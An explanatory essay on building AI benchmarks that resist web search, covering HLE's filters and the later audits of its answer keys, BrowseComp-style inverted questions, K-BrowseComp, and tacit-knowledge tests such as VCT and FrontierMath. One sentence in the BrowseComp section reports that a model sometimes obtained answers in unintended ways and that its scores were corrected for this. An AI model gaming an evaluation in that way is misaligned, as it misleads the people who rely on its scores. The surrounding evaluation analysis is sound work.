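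The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, because the experimenters wanted roughly half of the judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. Part of the group's gain may therefore reflect its low starting point, although it also finished about 9 points above the other group. The result fits a finding from Recchia's study of 192 people that showing judges arguments for both options helped them when the model was wrong.

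Carro's questions are not Google-proof. One of them depends on whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever flew, which anyone could check with a single search. The experiment shows that debate can correct a false belief in someone who relies on the debate alone. It doesn't show whether debate would help a judge who also has a browser, and questions like GPQA's are better suited to testing that.

### What more time would do

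A non-expert baseline cannot show that every searcher would still fail if given more time. GPQA reports that non-experts averaged 34% correct and over 35 minutes a question, but these averages are consistent with very different results from a longer search. Suppose people found 12% of the answers in 35 minutes and their chance of finding an answer stayed the same from minute to minute. After four hours, they would have found about 58% (1 − 0.88^(240/35) ≈ 0.58). But if everyone who was ever going to succeed did so in the first 20 minutes, the figure after four hours would still be 12%. To tell which case holds, evaluators would need to know when each success came or bring some of the searchers back for a second session.

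Given much more time, a non-expert can learn the subject and stop being a non-expert. The web has lecture notes, textbooks and worked problems on radioactive decay. The history graduate who had no hope of answering the generator question in ten minutes could probably answer it after studying these for a few months, but by then she would know a fair amount of nuclear physics.

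## Can models with search replace human searchers in checking questions?

GPQA and BrowseComp relied on paid people to try their questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is more than five times the size of GPQA, and its organisers used language models for much of this checking. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built HLE as a very hard academic exam for AI, with questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short answer that matches the key.

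Submitted questions had to be non-searchable, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The writers had an interest in believing that their own questions met this rule, so the organisers needed a way to check.

### From 70,000 submissions to 2,500 questions

The organisers' page on the *Humanity's Last Exam* benchmark, published by Scale Labs, describes a contest among nearly 1,000 specialists. The 50 best questions won $5,000 each and the next 500 won $500 each. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper.

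Each submission first went to several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A short-answer question went forward only if the models answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this screen.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then scored the questions against a rubric and sent comments to the writers. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions. Scale AI announced 3,000 questions at the launch in January 2025. Scale Labs counts 2,700 public questions plus a private set after review, and 2,500 after a clean-up that ended in April 2025.

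At launch, the leading models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. Several of them had also been used to screen out questions that models could answer, so their scores were low partly because of how the questions were selected. The same is true of GPQA's non-experts, who helped select the questions they were scored on. Summer Yue, Scale AI's director of research, said that even the few correct answers might be due to chance, since models' answers vary from one test to the next.

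### How the searchability filter works

A searchability filter removes questions whose answers a search tool finds. HLE's organisers ran theirs during the clean-up, after the difficulty screen and the expert review. They flagged a question as potentially searchable if a model answered it correctly with search and incorrectly without it. They then checked every flagged question by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find on the web. They used the search versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Perplexity's Sonar models, which answer questions from web results.

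The filter had to come after a difficulty screen like HLE's, or at least alongside it, because such a screen does little to keep out obscure facts. Without search, most models couldn't name the mayor of a small Norwegian town in 1911, so a question asking for the name would pass the screen even if the town's website listed every mayor and anyone could find the answer in a minute.

Comparing the two answers helps to separate what a model found from what it already knew. The audit matters because the comparison can't show whether the model found the answer itself or worked it out from information it found. On the generator question, a model without search might misremember molybdenum's half-life. With search, it could look up the right value, solve the equation and answer 17 hours. The filter would flag the question, but an auditor who found no page with the answer should keep it.

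Lucky guesses can make the filter flag questions it shouldn't and miss questions it should flag. With four options, a model that guesses both times has a 19% chance of being wrong without search and right with it (0.75 × 0.25), and the auditor has to sort out these false alarms. A model that can find the answer with search but has to guess without it would guess right a quarter of the time, and the filter would then miss the question. Auditors only check these missed questions if another model flags them.

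For the same reason, the filter never flags a question that its models can already answer closed-book. This did little harm in HLE, because the difficulty screen had removed most such questions. It would do more harm in a benchmark that copied the filter without the screen, or if an evaluator reran the filter with a newer model. The more questions a model can answer without search, the fewer it can flag, even when the first search result contains the answer. An evaluator could avoid this by dropping the comparison and asking the model to find a page that states the answer, which a person would then read.

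The drop from 2,700 questions to 2,500 doesn't show how many were searchable. The same clean-up also removed errors that the public had reported for a reward, and the organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a backup pool.

### What a filter misses

A model with search can screen out only the questions whose answers it finds. If it found 40% of the answers that web search can turn up, 60% of the questions it should reject would pass. Three such models whose failures were independent would together let through about 22% (0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

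Real tools tend to fail on the same questions. An answer in a scanned book or behind a login is hard for all of them to find, and the two GPT-4o versions, which come from the same company, probably search in much the same way. The table shows how much these shared failures matter. In every row, a tool finds 40% of the answers on average.

| How findable the answers are | Survive one tool | Survive three tools |
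|---|---|---|
| Each tool finds every answer with a 40% chance | 60% | 22% |
| Half the answers have a 70% chance, half have 10% | 60% | 38% |
| Half have an 80% chance, half have none | 60% | 50% |

In the last row, the second and third tools hardly help. They catch most of the easy questions the first tool missed, but none of the hard ones.

These figures also assume the auditor removes every findable question the tools flag. HLE's auditors removed only those whose answers were easy to find. If they kept one in five of the flagged questions because the answer took some effort to find, 68% of the findable questions would remain after a check with a single tool, instead of 60%.

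The 40% figure is invented, and an evaluator relying on a filter has to measure the real one. One way is to include control questions whose answers are known to be on the web and count how many the tool answers. With 100 controls and a true rate of 40%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way. The controls have to be as obscure as the real questions, or the test will overstate how well the tool searches.

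Another way borrows from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one tool finds the answers to 80 questions, another also finds 80, and 32 questions are on both lists, the estimated number of findable questions is:

80 × 80 / 32 = 200

This works only if the tools fail independently. In the second row of the table, with 200 findable questions, each tool would still find about 80, but the lists would share about 50. The estimate would then be 128, so the evaluator would greatly underestimate how many findable questions were left.

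### Wrong keys look Google-proof

A wrong answer key can make a question look Google-proof whether models or non-experts test it. If the key listed technetium-99m's half-life as 66 hours, models that correctly answered six hours would be marked wrong both with and without search, so the question would pass the difficulty screen and the searchability filter.

Keeping only the questions that models fail can therefore fill a benchmark with bad keys, even if few writers make mistakes. Suppose 5% of submissions have a wrong key. The models answer 85% of the sound questions correctly, and match a wrong key only 5% of the time. The share of wrong keys among the questions that pass is:

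(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.25

With these numbers, the screen raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys from 5% to 25%. It passes 19% of all submissions, roughly the same share as in HLE. If reviewers then caught half of the wrong keys and kept every sound question, about 14% of the remaining questions would still have wrong keys.

HLE's reviewers could easily miss such errors. They spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. This review was much weaker than GPQA's expert validation.

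### What the audits found

In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its search agent, Crow, and independent specialists to check HLE's chemistry and biology answers. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered the 321 questions in these fields that have no images. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

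An answer that contradicts a published paper may still be right, because papers can be wrong too. HLE's organisers ran their own review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported the result in a September 2025 revision of their paper. Experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule the organisers considered close to FutureHouse's. They argued that such disagreement is normal for questions at this level, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

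That defence is reasonable for some medical questions, but an exam that marks answers right or wrong needs questions with one defensible answer. If experts cannot agree on that answer, the question is unsuitable even if nobody has made a mistake. The organisers' lower figure is also about five times the 3.5% that Recchia's specialists found in GPQA Diamond, although those specialists could see worked solutions.

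The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several models then each tried the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections and a final reviewer chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The team could not settle the other 689, often because the answer depended on an unstated convention or on expertise they didn't have.

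Some of the 1,143 revisions to HLE changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. The models' scores give a rough estimate of how many questions had a change to their wording or answer. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points overall and 38.04 points on the questions with such changes. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total (9.95 / 38.04 ≈ 0.26). The scores of four of the other six models in the table give almost exactly the same share. Some of the changed questions had only faulty notation or a missing condition, not a wrong answer key.

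GPT-5.2 scored 14% on these questions before the corrections and 52% afterwards, compared with 43% on the whole corrected exam. All seven models did better on the corrected questions than on the whole exam, as one would expect if faults had let fairly easy questions through the difficulty screen. But the whole exam still includes the 689 unsettled questions, some of which probably have faulty answer keys that lower the average. The team also used models' answers as evidence when revising the questions, which may have shifted some keys towards answers that models tend to give. Zhai and several colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those tested, though these did not gain unusually much.

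Wrong answer keys also distorted HLE's measure of overconfidence. The exam asks models how confident they are, and Scale Labs treats high confidence combined with low accuracy as strong evidence that models make things up. But a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong, which makes it look overconfident. When Zhai and colleagues corrected the faulty questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on those questions. Over the whole exam it fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence was real.

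The organisers now maintain an updated version, HLE-Rolling, last released on 17 September 2026. They have spent a year cleaning it with internal checks and outside experts, and have replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. Choosing harder replacements again risks adding wrong answer keys unless somebody checks them first.

### What the money buys

HLE's prizes alone come to $200 for each of the final 2,500 questions, about as much as Rein estimates for writing and checking a GPQA question. The prizes rewarded writers for questions that models got wrong. Having two experts blindly answer each of the 2,700 reviewed questions, at GPQA's rate of about $25 per answer, would have cost about $135,000, roughly a quarter of the prize money. But $25 pays for only 15 minutes, many HLE questions would take longer, and some of the fields are so narrow that a second expert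 would be hard to find.

Models save the most money on searching. Three human attempts at each of 2,700 questions, at about $33 an attempt, would cost around $270,000. Testing each question on three tools, with and without search, takes 16,200 runs. Even if each run cost a dollar, and people then spent ten minutes auditing each of 500 flagged questions at $100 an hour, the total would be about $25,000.

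Models are also easier to reuse. A person who has spent half an hour on a question cannot come to it fresh, but an evaluator can run a tool on the whole set every few months and keep a record of each query and page. The runs are not exact repeats, because companies change their models and search indexes, often without changing the product name, and the web changes too. Repeated runs of one tool are also little evidence of what a different searcher would find.

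When a model finds a page with the answer, anyone can read the page, and it hardly matters that a model found it. A model's failure to find the answer is much weaker evidence that search can't answer the question, especially if nobody has measured how often the model misses answers. So models can take over throwing out questions that are easy to look up, but evaluators still need people to estimate how many of the remaining questions can be answered by searching.

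Evaluators don't need people to check every question. An evaluator could draw 100 short-answer questions at random from those that survive the filter and give each one to three skilled non-experts, for about $10,000. If they found no answers, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that such a team could answer no more than about 3% of the surviving questions (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If they found 20, the evaluator would know that the filter had missed many questions that people can answer by searching, and would have 20 examples of what its tools can't find.

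## How can an answer that is on the web be made hard to find?

A web page can state an answer plainly and still be very hard to find if nothing in the question leads a search engine to it. Inverted questions work this way because their loose clues leave out every name a searcher could type in.

A question writer who has read about *The Salt Ledger*, a novel invented for this example, might ask, "Which novel takes place mostly on an island, has a doctor as its narrator, ends with a letter, came out within a year of its author's divorce, and appeared in Finnish before it appeared in English?" Anyone who knows the title can check these clues in five lookups, but the clues are hard to search for without it, because many novels have islands and doctors in them and hardly any websites list novels by how they end.

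### A million candidates and five clues

Say there are a million novels, and each clue is true of one in twenty, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong novels that fit all five clues is:

1,000,000 × (1/20)⁵ ≈ 0.3

So the clues probably identify a single book, but a searcher still has to find it among a million. Even with a list of the 2,500 novels that satisfy the first two clues, she would have to go through half of it on average before reaching the right one. Most wrong novels fail the next clue she checks, so this would take about 1,300 lookups. At one a minute, she would need about 22 hours to find an answer that takes five minutes to check.

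A single clue that is too precise can make such a question easy to answer by searching. If the writer mentioned that the author had survived an avalanche, which might be true of one novelist in 10,000, that clue alone would leave about 100 novels, and a search for novelists and avalanches might well turn up the right one. Writers therefore prefer several loose clues to one precise clue, but the looser the clues, the more of them a question needs. Eleven clues that are each true of one novel in five leave about as few false matches as six that are each true of one in twenty.

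### Taking out the names

Software can do much of this rewriting. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which presents a search agent for medical questions, describes one procedure. A language model first looks up every name in a draft question to gather the information needed to describe the named thing indirectly. It then replaces dates with time ranges, places with descriptions of their function, and people with their occupations or relationships to others. It also replaces medical terms with symptoms, and exact figures with intervals or comparisons.

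Afterwards the model checks whether it missed any names, whether the question is still easy enough to answer from memory, and whether it still has only one answer. The last check matters because every replacement makes a clue less specific. Replacing a novel's year of publication with a decade, for example, means that roughly ten times as many novels fit.

Vague clues can also reveal a name when they are read together. Hundreds of cities hold a film festival and dozens stand on a lagoon, but most people who read both clues will think of Venice. *LoHoSearch* (2026) introduces a set of machine-written questions based on linked Wikipedia pages and tests them for this problem. A model describes each link between two pages without naming them, and software rejects the description if a search engine can locate the link directly or a language model can infer it. The software then tests all the descriptions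 of the same person, place or thing together.

### Chains and intersections

The question about *The Salt Ledger* is an intersection because its clues all describe the same book and a searcher can start with any of them. In a chain, each lookup depends on the one before. A chain might lead from the first winner of a regional book prize to the school where the winner taught, then to the school's architect, then to the architect's birthplace.

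A chain of four steps takes only four lookups if all goes well, but a searcher who gets each step right 80% of the time will reach the right town only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). She may not notice a mistake, because if two schools have the same name and she picks the wrong one, she will still end up with a real architect and a real town. With an intersection, she can test any candidate against every clue.

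A writer can be sure of the answer more easily with a chain than with an intersection, because each step in a chain usually has only one answer. A prize has one first winner, for example, and a school usually has one architect. An intersection has a single answer only if nothing else fits all the clues.

### BrowseComp's rules

BrowseComp made inverted questions a standard test for search agents. The five quick searches and the ten-minute test with another person were not its only checks. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, each question also needed one short, indisputable answer that would not change over time, and the models of the day, including GPT-4o with and without browsing, o1 and an early version of Deep Research, had to fail the question. The search check covered only the first page of Google results for each query.

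Five searches are a weak test, because the writer may not think of the query that works, and the answer might be on the second page of results. An answer that is missing from the first page today could also appear there tomorrow. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025), in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, noticed that the same query returned pages in a different order each time.

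Even so, the rules kept out questions that a single search can answer. Allabadi and colleagues tried 60 BrowseComp questions on Open Deep Research, a free program that wrote one query, opened the top result and answered from that page. It got none right, and neither did two commercial systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google. The team then changed the program to split each question into its constraints, search for them separately and use what it found to ask new questions. The new version solved six.

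### Does only one answer fit?

The writer of an inverted question can easily show that her answer fits the clues, but she can't prove that no other answer does. For the novel question, she would have to check a million books. An average of 0.3 false matches implies a 27% chance that at least one other novel fits (1 − e^−0.31 ≈ 0.27). A sixth clue, also true of one novel in twenty, would cut that chance to under 2%.

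This still assumes that the clues are independent, which real clues rarely are. Novels that appear in Finnish before English are often by Nordic writers, and the Nordic countries have many islands. If a quarter of the novels that fit the other four clues had come out in Finnish first, instead of one in twenty, the expected number of false matches would rise to about 1.6, and the chance of at least one would be 79%.

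Like a wrong key, a rival answer makes a question look more Google-proof than it is.

Benchmark makers have used models to look for rival answers. For *LiveBrowseComp*, several language models suggested as many answers as they could, and people checked whether any others also met every condition. *K-BrowseComp* investigated whenever a tested model gave a definite answer that differed from the key. Both methods can catch only the rival answers that a model thinks of, so they are likely to miss obscure ones. The final checks in *LoHoSearch* are weaker because they confirm only that the question matches its source facts and that the intended answer meets all the conditions, which doesn't rule out a second answer.

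### K-BrowseComp, by hand and by machine

K-BrowseComp applies the method to Korea. Seventeen people wrote its 300 questions by hand, 160 of them chains and 140 intersections. Lee and colleagues required each question to concern something specifically Korean and to have at least four steps or constraints. The answer had to be hard to reach by direct search but easy to verify from public text.

The writers could not use pages behind a login or paywall, or files that a searcher would have to download and open, such as PDFs or spreadsheets. This excluded questions that were hard only because a tool couldn't open a file. The answer could not be the title of a page if that page would let a searcher skip the intended steps. Writers could test their drafts on models with web access but could not use models to write or revise them. Lee and colleagues then checked every question and its sources themselves.

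Paid contributors received about $60 to $70 for 10 to 15 questions, or $4 to $7 each. Rein estimated that a GPQA question cost about $200. Inverted questions are cheaper partly because their writers don't need years of training in a field, though the Korean figure of $4 to $7 leaves out the researchers' own writing and checking.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether a model could also write such questions. With simple instructions, its questions were too easy or badly defined. The questions improved when the team gave the model difficult human-written examples or told it to target known weaknesses of search agents. For the final set, the team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one Korean web page at a time. The agent worked backwards from the page to a question, leaving out the answer, the web address and the most revealing name.

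Each draft question had to pass three tests in order. First, the agent ran several web searches and rewrote the question if the answer appeared in the results. Then, to check that the question was well formed, a second model had to extract the right answer from the whole page. Finally, to check that the question was difficult, two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, both had to fail to answer it with web search but no direct access to the page.

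The second test keeps out senseless questions, which would easily pass the third. But a model that sees only one page can't check whether another page supports a different answer. A draft question could therefore pass all three tests and still have two valid answers.

Of 268 candidate questions, 100 passed, 55 of them on the first attempt, 32 on the second, and 13 on the third or fourth. At least one of the two smaller models solved 66 of the 168 rejects, and for most of the rejects, the answer appeared directly in search results. So in at least 85 cases, nearly a third of the candidates, an agent trying to write hard-to-find questions chose a fact that a simple search could find. A writer who doesn't test questions with a search is likely to make the same mistake.

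The machine-written questions were easier for people than the human-written ones, but harder for GPT-5.5. In the half-hour trial, native Korean speakers solved one of 30 human-written questions and eight of 30 machine-written ones. GPT-5.5 solved 15 and 11 of the same questions. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because 59 of the 100 machine-written questions depend on reading a table, list, database or similar page correctly, which people often do better than models once they have found the page.

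GPT-5.5 scored 26% on the full machine-written set. Lee and colleagues report this separately from its score on the human-written questions, because they had kept only questions that other models failed.

### BrowseComp scores since 2025

Search agents could soon answer many of BrowseComp's questions. In April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing answered about 2% of them. According to Allabadi and colleagues, most of the systems in OpenAI's first tests scored below 10%, but the best reached about 50%. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* lists that system, Deep Research, at 51.5%.

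The table shows the scores of individual systems since then. The later figures come from lists kept by Steel.dev and LLM Reference (*BrowseComp*), from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| System | Date | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | April 2025 | 51.5% | Wizwand |
| ChatGPT agent | 2025 | 68.9% | Wizwand |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
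| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 83.7% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.4% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 92.1% | LLM Reference |

Several agents working together can do slightly better. Steel.dev lists 92.2% for four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and 93.3% for a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which scores 88.0% alone. Developers measured most of these scores themselves, using different tools and limits, so a gap of a point or two means little.

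The rise from GPT-4o's 2% to Deep Research's 51.5% in the first month also partly reflects how the questions were selected. A question could enter the set only if models including GPT-4o failed it, so GPT-4o's score was bound to be close to zero. An early version of Deep Research had to fail too, yet the finished product solved half the questions. Luck on a second try may explain some of that gain, but hardly all of it.

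Part of the later progress comes from searching for longer. The 1,300 lookups that would take a person 22 hours are much less of an obstacle for a program. Anthropic limited how many tokens (short pieces of words) Claude Opus 4.6 could process before answering. Raising the limit from one million to ten million clearly improved its accuracy, although most questions didn't need that many.

Better searching mattered as well. With the same average number of tokens, Opus 4.6 scored about 20 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained nothing from a higher token limit. Anthropic corrected Opus 4.6's figures for runs in which the model had obtained answers in unintended ways, which lowered its best single-agent score by only about a quarter of a point.

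A score of 92.1% leaves about 100 questions unsolved. Some may have more than one correct answer or depend on a page that has since changed, so even a perfect searcher might not reach 100%.

### Why did GPT-5.5 score only 46% on the Korean questions?

On K-BrowseComp's 300 human-written questions, GPT-5.5 scored 45.67%, compared with 84.4% on BrowseComp. The gap was larger for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, which scored 30% on K-BrowseComp and 83.4% on BrowseComp. The two tests differ in language and in several other ways, so the use of Korean may not fully explain the lower scores.

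One possible explanation for the gap is the limit of ten searches per question that Lee and colleagues set for every model. GPT-5.5 used 7.1 searches on average when it was right and 9.2 when it was wrong, so many of its 163 wrong attempts must have reached the limit. If the wrong attempts that stopped early used five searches on average, about 84% of the wrong attempts reached the limit. If more searching had corrected half of these, the score would have been about 68%. On these assumptions, the limit would explain slightly more than half of the gap.

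That rescue rate is a guess, and the available experiments don't settle it. Lee and colleagues raised the limit from 10 searches to 20 for two weaker models on a sample of 100 questions. Google's Gemma 4 went from 29% to 28%, and the Korean model K-EXAONE went from 12% to 16%. Both changes are small enough to be noise. But Anthropic's results suggest that strong models benefit from a larger budget even when weak ones don't, so GPT-5.5 might have gained more.

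OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, tested search budgets on BrowseComp itself. Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% with 25 search turns, close to the 90.8% in OpenAI's comparison table. A strong model can therefore do very well on BrowseComp with a fairly modest budget, which makes the ten-search limit look less important. However, 25 turns is still well above ten searches, and one turn may include several queries.

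The search engine can matter more than the number of searches. When Lee and colleagues switched from Perplexity's search service to Exa's, Gemma's score on the sample dropped from 29% to 17%, while K-EXAONE's rose from 12% to 15%. Gemma's drop suggests that Exa missed useful Korean pages or ranked them too low for Gemma to use. The subject of the question also made a difference. GPT-5.5 scored 51% on entertainment and 50% on sport, but only 25% on science and academia. Lee and colleagues think this is because the web covers popular subjects better, but the science category has only 20 questions.

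Still, many failures came after the models had found relevant pages, so better indexing would not fix them. Some models settled on a candidate that fitted a few of the clues and then looked only for facts about that candidate. Others searched for each clue separately but never worked out which candidate satisfied them all. In chained questions, they sometimes carried the wrong person or place into the next step.

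Knowing Korean is clearly not enough to answer these questions, though the language may add to their difficulty. The Korean-developed models scored at most 10.33%, but they are also weaker agents in general, and one produced so many faulty search commands that it could not be scored. Stronger evidence comes from the native speakers, who succeeded only once on the human-written questions, which suggests that these are hard even for people who read Korean fluently.

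The gap may also reflect how many questions models can answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without search, counting a question as solved if at least one of four tries was right. If models have learned fewer obscure facts about Korea, they have to search for more of the answers on K-BrowseComp. Testing models on K-BrowseComp without search would help to check this.

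K-BrowseComp is also newer, so its writers could test their drafts on much stronger models than BrowseComp's writers, who used models from early 2025 or before. A new set of English questions, written against the models of 2026, might therefore also have lowered GPT-5.5's score. To separate these causes, someone would have to run GPT-5.5 on both the new English set and K-BrowseComp, using the same search engine and varying the number of searches.

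## What if the answer is not on the web at all?

A persistent search agent can solve an inverted question because some page contains the answer. Evaluators can also ask for answers that no page contains. The answer may be practical know-how that specialists never publish, a solution that the author of a new problem keeps private, the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, or the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. But evaluators then have no page to check their own answer key against.

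### Know-how that nobody publishes

Suppose a violin maker's varnish stays sticky only on instruments she dries in the back room, and the problem stops when she moves the drying rack. A question that describes the fault and asks for its most likely cause would be hard to look up, because no web page is about her back room, but another violin maker might recognise the problem at once.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) collects questions like this from laboratory work. In *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Chow quotes one of the test's makers, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Donoughe says the knowledge they were looking for includes "material that is socially passed down from more experienced colleagues".

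According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, averaging almost six years of research experience, contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited them double-blind. The team then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, and 322 remained, 221 of them with an image.

To get an expert baseline, the team asked virologists questions about the methods they had named as their strengths and let them use the internet. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) points out that the virologists had not helped to write or review the questions they were given. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions chosen for them.

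OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a similar multiple-choice set, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. To answer its tacit-knowledge questions, an outsider would have to know people in the field or track down whoever wrote the relevant papers. Only people who have tried a procedure themselves are supposed to be able to answer the troubleshooting questions about it. Although OpenAI never published the set, its Deep Research model scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, above the 80th-percentile score of 63% among experts with PhDs.

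That result counts against the idea that the answers aren't written down. The answer options probably helped, but a model that had learned nothing relevant from text would be unlikely to beat most experts. SecureBio's explanation for its own test is that models combine fragments from papers, online forums and patents into something like the advice of hundreds of specialists. The answer may therefore be spread across many pages even if no single page states it.

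A later set, TroubleshootingBench, makes this harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that scientists wrote down procedures they had personally used, and had to change several steps significantly if a procedure came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each procedure, each describing a realistic mistake and the failure it caused. After independent review, the set had 52 procedures and 156 questions. The answers are short free text, not multiple choice.

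Twelve other PhD experts tried TroubleshootingBench, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for the questions it refused to answer. OpenAI thinks the set may soon stop distinguishing between strong models and is considering retiring it.

### Can anyone trust a key with no document behind it?

The violin maker's answer depends on her memory of what worked. If she moved the rack in April, the warmer weather, rather than the move, may have dried the varnish, and she would never know. Other violin makers weren't there, so they could only tell her whether her explanation sounds right.

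VCT's answer keys depend on agreement among a few virologists, and agreement does help. If nine experts each have a 60% chance of picking the right one of two options, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 73% of the time. In the Gryphon set, the experts' consensus matched 80% of the keys, compared with 63% for a strong individual. But experts who learned a technique from the same people may share the same mistakes, in which case a ninth opinion adds very little.

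The expert baseline does little to show that VCT's answer keys are correct. Its experts matched only 22.1% of them, so by the reasoning Rein applied to GPQA, up to 78% could be flawed.

The models' answers are better evidence that the keys are sound. In SecureBio's tests for OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra matched the key on 57.8% of the questions it didn't refuse. A model that has never seen the key should rarely match a wrong one, so probably no more than about 42% of the keys are wrong. The share could be far lower, because many of the mismatches must be the model's own mistakes. This argument fails if the model has learned the virologists' misconceptions from their papers. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models' answers consistently differ from the key. The experts may have got those wrong, but another panel of experts might not be able to settle them.

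An evaluator can avoid relying on opinion by using a measurement as the answer key. Measurements have errors too, but they don't depend on people agreeing about the answer. OpenAI has introduced three tests in which a model predicts laboratory results that scientists have measured but not published. GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional threshold on all three. Every batch of questions requires an experiment, unless a laboratory already has suitable unpublished results.

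Questions based on experts' opinions are cheaper. At GPQA's rate of about $200 a question, writing and checking 500 submissions would cost $100,000, or about $310 for each of the 322 that VCT kept.

### New problems with private solutions

Mathematicians can make up a problem and solve it before anyone else has seen it. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of such problems. More than 70 mathematicians worked on it, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). They designed the problems so that neither brute-force calculation nor a familiar template would solve them. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

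The answers are mostly numbers or formulas, which a program can easily compare with the key, but the writer has to avoid several traps. A chessboard puzzle illustrates them. There are 12,988,816 ways to cover an eight-by-eight board with dominoes. Nobody will guess that number, but many web pages give it. The number for a 14-by-22 board appears on far fewer pages, but a formula from 1961 works for every rectangle, so checking a question's originality means searching for a published method as well as a published number.

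If the writer cuts off two opposite corners of the chessboard, the number of ways to cover it with dominoes becomes zero, because both corners have the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour. Proving this takes some insight, but someone could guess zero without the proof. If she cuts out two squares of different colours instead, the number may not be on any web page, but a short program can count the coverings in less than a second.

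FrontierMath explicitly prohibits guessable answers, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises doubts about whether benchmarks of this type clearly test reasoning. It cites earlier research in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect steps, which a numerical answer key cannot detect.

Models can search the web during the test as long as the solutions stay private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the benchmark's hardest, research-level problems, says that models may use web search and look up mathematics papers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 problems used in that test and their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 private.

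### The FrontierMath correction of June 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags seemed valid. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

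Not every error makes an answer key wrong, but if the third of problems with fatal errors all had wrong keys, a model that solved every sound problem would have scored only about 67%. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's company blog, reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. That fits Rein's argument that errors distort scores much more than they distort comparisons between models.

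The share of faulty problems is about twelve times the 3.5% that Recchia's specialists disputed in GPQA Diamond, probably in large part because FrontierMath problems are harder to check. A GPQA validator needs about 15 minutes for a question, but a second mathematician might need a whole day for a FrontierMath problem. At $100 an hour and eight hours per problem, having each of the 350 problems solved blind once would cost $280,000, and the second mathematician would get stuck on some of them.

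Errors in the answer key can also go unnoticed for a long time in a set this hard. When a strong model keeps giving the same "wrong" answer, people start to suspect the key only if models can already solve most of the set. So answer keys may be least reliable when the benchmark is new and its scores attract the most attention.

### Problems nobody has solved

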